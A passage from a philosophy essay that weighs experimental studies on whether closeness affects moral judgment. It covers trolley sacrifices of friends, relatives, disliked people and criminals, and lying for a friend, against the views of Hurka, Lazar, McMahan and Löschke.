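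*Do Social Relationships Influence Moral Judgment?* (2025) gives little support to Hurka's view that constraints have more force between people who are close. In its first study, 454 Chinese adults imagined that a parent, a boss, a colleague or a salesperson had wronged them, and rated how immoral this was from one to seven. They judged parents least harshly and salespeople most harshly, about 0.6 points apart. A later study with Chinese and American participants also found that parents were judged least harshly. However, none of the wrongdoers was a friend, and some of the acts are hardly wrongs within a family. In one, you do 80 per cent of a job and your parents give you half the pay, which many families would consider generous.

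### A friend on the track

Trolley experiments usually involve strangers because psychologists want to keep participants objective, according to the Psychonomic Society's *Am I my brother's keeper*. *Latent Fairness in Adults’ Relationship-Based Moral Judgments* instead reports experiments in which the one person whose death would save several others was a relative, a best friend, a criminal or somebody the participant disliked. Participants opposed sacrificing a best friend, and opposed sacrificing a relative even more strongly. They leaned towards sacrificing people they disliked, and even more towards sacrificing criminals.

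Participants judged the sacrifice morally, which comes closer to measuring permissibility than a prediction about the police does. But the experiments don't test Lazar's case, because in them the loved one is the person who would die. Someone who thinks we may never kill an innocent person would also refuse to sacrifice her brother, so love and the constraint both count against the sacrifice. In Lazar's case they conflict, since the mother has to kill a stranger to save her daughter.

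The results for disliked people matter more to that debate. It seemed that diverting a meteor onto a colleague would be no easier to justify if he were a bully, which supported McMahan's doubt that partiality carries over from helping to killing. Participants leaned towards sacrificing disliked people, but this alone does not show that McMahan is wrong, because many people would also sacrifice a stranger to save several. However, participants were more willing to sacrifice a criminal than someone they merely disliked, so their opinion of the victim evidently affected their judgment about killing.

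Lazar could take this as a sign that partiality does carry over, but then dislike and contempt would carry over too. If we trust these participants about their brothers, we need a reason not to trust them about people they can't stand, and the experiment doesn't provide one.

### What such answers can settle

In the *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* on moral dilemmas, Conway and Kahane discuss how much we can learn from studies like these. Conway thinks dilemmas can't tell us whether ordinary people are deontologists or utilitarians, but that they help explain the psychology behind moral judgments. Kahane suggests that the dilemmas we care about go far beyond trolleys, and whether to lie for a friend is certainly one of them.

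Surveys can check a philosopher's claim about what people think. If Löschke is wrong that many people would accept the lie to the wife, his argument loses part of its basis. But widespread acceptance wouldn't show that the lie is permissible, just as the Venezuelan figure doesn't show that perjury is permissible in Venezuela. Majorities have sometimes approved of terrible things. Philosophers who rely on intuitions also usually mean judgments that survive reflection, and a ten-minute questionnaire rarely gives people time to reflect much.

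Experiments can also show that an intuition depends on something that should not matter. Weidman and colleagues found that participants were less inclined to protect a friend when they thought about the situation in the third person, using their own names. One of them, Walter Sowden, writes for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, that this probably helped participants see things more objectively. A partialist might object that distance makes people overlook what gives them a reason to protect the offender, that he is *their* friend. But a man called Tom who asks himself "What should Tom do about his best friend?" still knows whose friend it is. He has the same reasons but feels them less strongly, so at least part of his original willingness to lie seems to have come from the strength of the feeling.

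This finding does not show which answer is right, because strong feeling sometimes helps us notice what matters. A man who felt nothing when his friend was in trouble might overlook a real duty. So the finding gives us reason to reconsider a verdict we reached while emotions were strong, but only weak reason to reject one we still hold after calming down.

In nearly all the questions about lying, participants also imagine being the driver's friend. They know what it is to owe a friend something, but they have only a general idea of the pedestrian and his family. If they imagined being the pedestrian's wife instead, probably far fewer would think that friendship excused the false testimony. Those answers would be partial too, and counting both sets would not tell us which to believe.
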